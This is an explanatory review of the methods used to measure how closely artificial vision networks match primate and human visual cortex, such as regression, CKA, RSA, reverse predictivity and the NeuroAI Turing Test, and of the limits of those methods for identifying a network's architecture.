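Nobody knows the brain's true architecture, so brain recordings cannot show whether an alignment measure identifies the right one. In *System identification of neural systems*, Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung therefore used six trained networks of known architecture as stand-ins for the brain: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The candidate models had the same six architectures. The candidate that matched a stand-in's architecture had been trained on the same photographs but, except for the MLP-Mixer, had started from different random weights.

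With linear regression, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored higher. Someone who had recorded from ResNet18 without knowing what it was could have concluded that it was recurrent, because the closest match was CORnet-S, a recurrent network.

The researchers also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA:

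CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

*X* and *Y* contain the two systems' responses to the same images, with each unit's mean subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Networks A and B would score a perfect 1 with each other. CKA identified the correct architecture for every target, although some wrong candidates came close.

These conditions were ideal because the targets had no noise, the researchers sampled 3,000 units per layer, and the correct architecture was always among the candidates. In a more realistic test, they left out the exact architecture and tried to identify only the target's family. They scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers on how well they matched two convolutional networks and one transformer. The two families' scores overlapped in almost every layer. For the convolutional ResNet34, the families did not differ reliably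 in six layers when scored with regression and in seven when scored with CKA.

The overlap may arise because the measures miss real differences, or because convolutional networks and transformers respond quite similarly after training on the same photographs. In either case, an overall similarity score is a poor way to find out whether the brain uses something like convolution.

Photographs and rendered objects also distinguished the architectures better than pictures of texture and noise did, even in early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise for V1 and V2, so its comparisons in those areas may be among the least able to identify an architecture. Han and her co-authors also found that AlexNet predicted macaque neurons as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better. If even a correct model scores no higher than that, a better architecture could hardly outscore AlexNet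 on macaque neurons.

### Strong signals and weak ones

Similarity scores can also miss computations that produce only weak signals. *Representation Biases* describes a network that learned two tasks at once from 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the answer to the easy task accounted for more than half of the variance in its last hidden layer, and the answer to the hard task for about 5 per cent.

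In representational similarity analysis (RSA), this network scored as very similar to one that had learned only the easy task and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even score as less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks. A hard feature can be computed in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity.

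Andrew Lampinen and his co-authors suggest that architectures may differ so little in brain alignment because the scores mostly reflect simple features that almost any architecture learns. This assumes that brains and vision networks behave similarly. Their demonstrations used small artificial tasks, so it is unknown how much of the vision results the explanation accounts for.

### A measure that is sensitive to tuning

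*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) introduces sparse component alignment (SCA), a measure that does depend on the direction of the axes. SCA first breaks a table of responses down into 20 components, using only positive numbers. In the human ventral stream, some of these components respond mainly to faces, places, bodies, text or food. SCA then records which pairs of images have the same strongest component. It repeats both steps 50 times, because the breakdown varies from run to run, and correlates the resulting table for the brain with the one for the network.

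The researchers applied several measures to fMRI responses from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Besides the ventral stream, they looked at the lateral stream, which processes motion and social information, and the dorsal stream, which helps guide action. The table gives the results for AlexNet. Scores can be compared within a row but not between measures.

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
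|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, untrained | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Linear predictivity, trained | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA, trained | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

By linear predictivity, the trained network matched the dorsal stream best, and training roughly doubled the score in all three streams. By SCA, the trained network matched the ventral stream far better than the other two, where it scored close to the untrained network. The apparent benefit of training on object photographs therefore depends on the measure. With SCA, it is largely confined to the ventral stream, as the traditional division would suggest, since that stream is the one assigned to object recognition.

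SCA is less useful for distinguishing between architectures, since the other networks in the study, including ResNet50 and a vision transformer, showed a similar pattern to AlexNet. SCA also uses only the strongest component for each image, so it ignores much of the response.

### Predictions for new kinds of images

A model that captures how a neuron works should predict the neuron's response to any image. Yifei Ren and Pouya Bashivan tested this in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, using recordings from V4 in three macaques. They fitted regressions on pictures of objects against random backgrounds, then predicted responses to new pictures of the same kind and to synthetic patterns that did not resemble any object.

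Predictions from ResNet50, a typical network, correlated with the recordings at more than 0.6 for 85 per cent of sites when the pictures showed objects, but for only 38 per cent when the pictures were synthetic. For another 40 per cent of sites, the correlation on synthetic images was below 0.4. Fitting the regression on synthetic images instead improved the predictions for those images, but these fits barely transferred to pictures of objects.

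The network's features could therefore describe the neurons' responses to either set of images, but only with weights fitted separately to each set. Such a fit summarizes a neuron's responses to one kind of image well, but it is a poor account of what the neuron computes. Among the 38 models tested, those trained adversarially often transferred better, while a model's accuracy on unusual pictures of objects did not predict how well it transferred.

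### Latent dimensionality

Another possible explanation of high scores is that some networks simply give the regression more to work with. A network's latent dimensionality is roughly the number of independent directions in which its responses vary. A common estimate is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*th principal component. Four components with variances of 4, 4, 4 and 4 give 256 / 64 = 4. Variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1 have the same total but give 256 / 172, or about 1.5.

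Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported in 2024 that networks with higher latent dimensionality tended to predict held-out responses better, in both monkey recordings and human fMRI. They considered high dimensionality a real advantage because such networks also learned new categories better. But a network with many varied features may contain some that help predict almost any neuron's responses, whether or not the network computes what the brain computes. Testing on held-out images reduces this effect, because useless dimensions make overfitting more likely, but doesn't remove it, because varied dimensions still provide more combinations of features to fit to the responses.

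Dimensionality alone cannot explain a network's brain-alignment score. In 2023, Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues published a theory that takes into account both how a network's variance is spread over its dimensions and how well those dimensions line up with the brain's responses. Networks that differ in both respects can reach the same score.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed dimensionality directly. They trained ResNet50 without labels, using SimCLR, and added a term to the objective that made the variance fall more steeply from one component to the next. The architecture and training images stayed the same. The resulting networks had lower effective dimensionality and predicted macaque IT less well than an ordinary SimCLR network, which fits the idea that high dimensionality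 raises scores. But the decline in prediction depended more on the weight given to the extra term than on how steeply the variance fell, so lower dimensionality may not have caused it.

Architecture and training data can both affect the dimensionality of a network's features, so dimensionality is not strictly a competing explanation for its score. But a change in either could raise the score by making the features more varied, without making them more like the brain's.

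### The critique by Bowers and colleagues

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that predicting responses to a large, uncontrolled set of images does not test any hypothesis about which features produce the prediction. In photographs, many features occur together. Bananas are curved and yellow, so a network that responds to yellow could predict the response of a neuron that responds to the curve. A psychologist would vary shape and colour separately to see which changes the response. According to Bowers and colleagues, networks fail to reproduce most findings from such experiments, and models should have to explain those findings before they are called good models of human vision.

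DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied that the critics had offered no better model. They argued that a theory of vision has to make predictions for any image, and that progress is easier to see with a shared set of tests than with a separate model for each phenomenon. They invited critics to add psychological experiments to Brain-Score. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others argued that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so it is normal for particular networks to fail as the research proceeds.

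Neither reply shows that current scores identify mechanisms. An experiment on Brain-Score can be well controlled, but averaging its score with dozens of others hides which hypothesis it supports. The modellers have a stronger case when they argue that models need to work on any image, since a theory of one illusion explains little about how people see photographs.

Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers claimed in 2024 that networks predict IT largely because of how they process the background. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) answers that IT carries information unrelated to an object's category, so a good model of IT should carry it too. That is a fair point, but a network and IT might still obtain this information in different ways.

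### Predicting network units from neurons

One proposed remedy is to also run the regression in reverse, predicting the network's units from the brain's responses, as Chen and Bonner did with fMRI data. Suppose two of a network's ten units are enough to predict every neuron perfectly, and the other eight respond to things the neurons ignore. A regression from units to neurons could give those eight units weights of zero and still predict perfectly, but the reverse regression could predict only the first two units.

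Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested how well recordings from macaque IT predict the units of neural networks. The recordings covered 288 sites in two monkeys, according to *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), an abstract on the work. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the monkeys saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained many units that the IT recordings could not predict. Predictions from one monkey to the other worked equally well in both directions, so the method does not automatically produce this asymmetry. The units that IT could predict also predicted human behaviour better than the other units did.

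A few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of IT, so some of the "unique" units might become predictable with more recordings. The comparison between monkeys does not rule this out, because both its predictors and its targets were small samples of neurons.

Reverse prediction can separate networks that tie on the usual measure, but it does not show whether architecture or training caused the difference. Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that a change in architecture (larger networks) and a change in training (using a single task) both improved ordinary predictions while making reverse predictions worse.

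In the experiment by Kostousov and colleagues, the share of variance that neurons explained in the network's units rose from 12 to 29 per cent with the architecture held constant. The researchers also report a combined score,

2*FR* / (*F* + *R*),

where *F* is the variance explained in the neurons and *R* the variance explained in the units. It rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. They describe the loss in ordinary predictions as modest, but these figures imply that *F* fell from more than half to about a third. Low reverse scores can therefore be a result of training, though correcting them in this way was costly.

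### Comparing models with other brains

A noise ceiling based on repeated presentations to one animal may be an unfair target, because no two brains are identical. Feather and colleagues propose a "NeuroAI Turing Test", in which a model has to resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. Researchers choose a measure, then calculate the distance between every pair of animals and from the model to each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A complete model of the brain would also have to pass the test for behaviour.

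On a widely used set of IT recordings, models already reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals. The paper concludes that the field needs harder tests more than small gains on this dataset.

The pass mark, which is the level of agreement between two monkeys' brains, rests on only one pair of animals, and with so little data a test can easily miss a real difference. *Representation Biases* gives another reason for caution. Two brains might perform the same difficult computation with different patterns of activity. Their agreement would then mainly reflect the easy features, and a model could match it without performing the difficult computation.

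The NeuroAI Turing Test also does not separate the effects of architecture from those of data, because several architectures may meet its standard. The best models in the study by Höfling and colleagues had already met it by linear predictivity.

The meaning of a high score therefore depends heavily on how alignment is measured. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's neural responses from another's, and applying it both from model to brain and from brain to model. They looked for such a mapping by training copies of AlexNet as stand-ins for animals, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training images.

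Linear regression predicted one copy of the network from another only moderately well in the middle layers, because each layer ends with a nonlinear activation function. Before this function was applied, the copies' responses were almost linearly related. A mapping that undid the function, applied a linear fit and then reapplied the function predicted the copies much better and also distinguished their layers better. Matching units one to one was too strict, and a seven-layer network used as the mapping was so flexible that it blurred the differences between layers.

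This method is more promising for studying architecture because the best mapping revealed a detail of how the networks compute. With brain data, it favoured TDANN, the network with a simulated sheet of cortex. TDANN differs from ordinary networks in both training objective and layout, so interpreting even this result requires matched networks.

Höfling and colleagues compare how well a model predicts different brain regions with how well another person's brain predicts them. A region such as V4 in one person predicts some regions of another person's brain well and others poorly, and this profile was very stable from person to person. A model layer that matches V4 should have the same profile, but even in top-ranked models it often differed, and models with tied scores could have very different profiles. The method finds differences that a single score does not show, but the 47 models varied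 in training as well as architecture, so those differences cannot be attributed to either.

### Which dimensions a model recovers

Two models can also explain the same amount of variance in a brain area while predicting different parts of its response. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for identifying those parts and calls the result a recovery profile.

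They first divide the repeated presentations of each image into two halves and predict one half of a person's brain responses from the other. The patterns across voxels that come up reliably are the dimensions a model ought to recover. Next they predict the same brain area from a model and check how much of each dimension lies within the patterns the model can produce. If *u* is a dimension of length 1 and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the model's predictions, the coverage is

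‖*Q*ᵀ*u*‖².

In an area with two voxels, let the dimension *u* be (1, 0) and suppose the model's predictions vary only along (0.8, 0.6). The overlap is 0.8, and the coverage is its square, 0.64. Coverage ranges from 0, when the model's predictions miss the dimension completely, to 1, when they include all of it.

The study used 515 photographs that eight people had seen repeatedly, and four network architectures, each tested with trained weights and with random weights. Nakamura and colleagues then selected pairs of sources whose prediction accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. When both sources were human brains, their average coverage differed by less than 0.035 in 90 per cent of pairs. Among 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks with the same architecture, 23 differed by more than 0.035, and in 21 of these the trained network had higher coverage.

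The method therefore separates the effect of training from that of architecture when the pairs are matched in this way. An untrained network can match a trained one in accuracy in early visual areas while missing dimensions that other people's brains share, so a high score there does not show that it captures those dimensions. The same comparison could test the effect of architecture, using different networks trained on the same images, or of visual diet, using one network trained on different images. So far the method has been applied only to V1 to V4, so whether IT would give the same result is unknown.

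### Images chosen to tell models apart

All these remedies use responses to images chosen for other reasons. Researchers can instead look for images for which the models make different predictions. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* notice describes a review of this approach by Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte, who call such images controversial stimuli. The approach answers part of Bowers's objection, because each image tests one hypothesis against another.

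*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained version. The two models predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers used each model to create images that should raise or lower a given neuron's response by set amounts, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. The models differed greatly in how well their images controlled the neurons. Both were versions of ResNet50, which suggests that the difference came from training.

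To test wiring with the same approach, Han and her co-authors suggest checking whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution to a neuron's response. A single fully connected layer allows such interactions, but a single layer of small local filters does not. The test would be most informative in early visual areas, because after several local layers even a convolutional network can combine information from the whole image.
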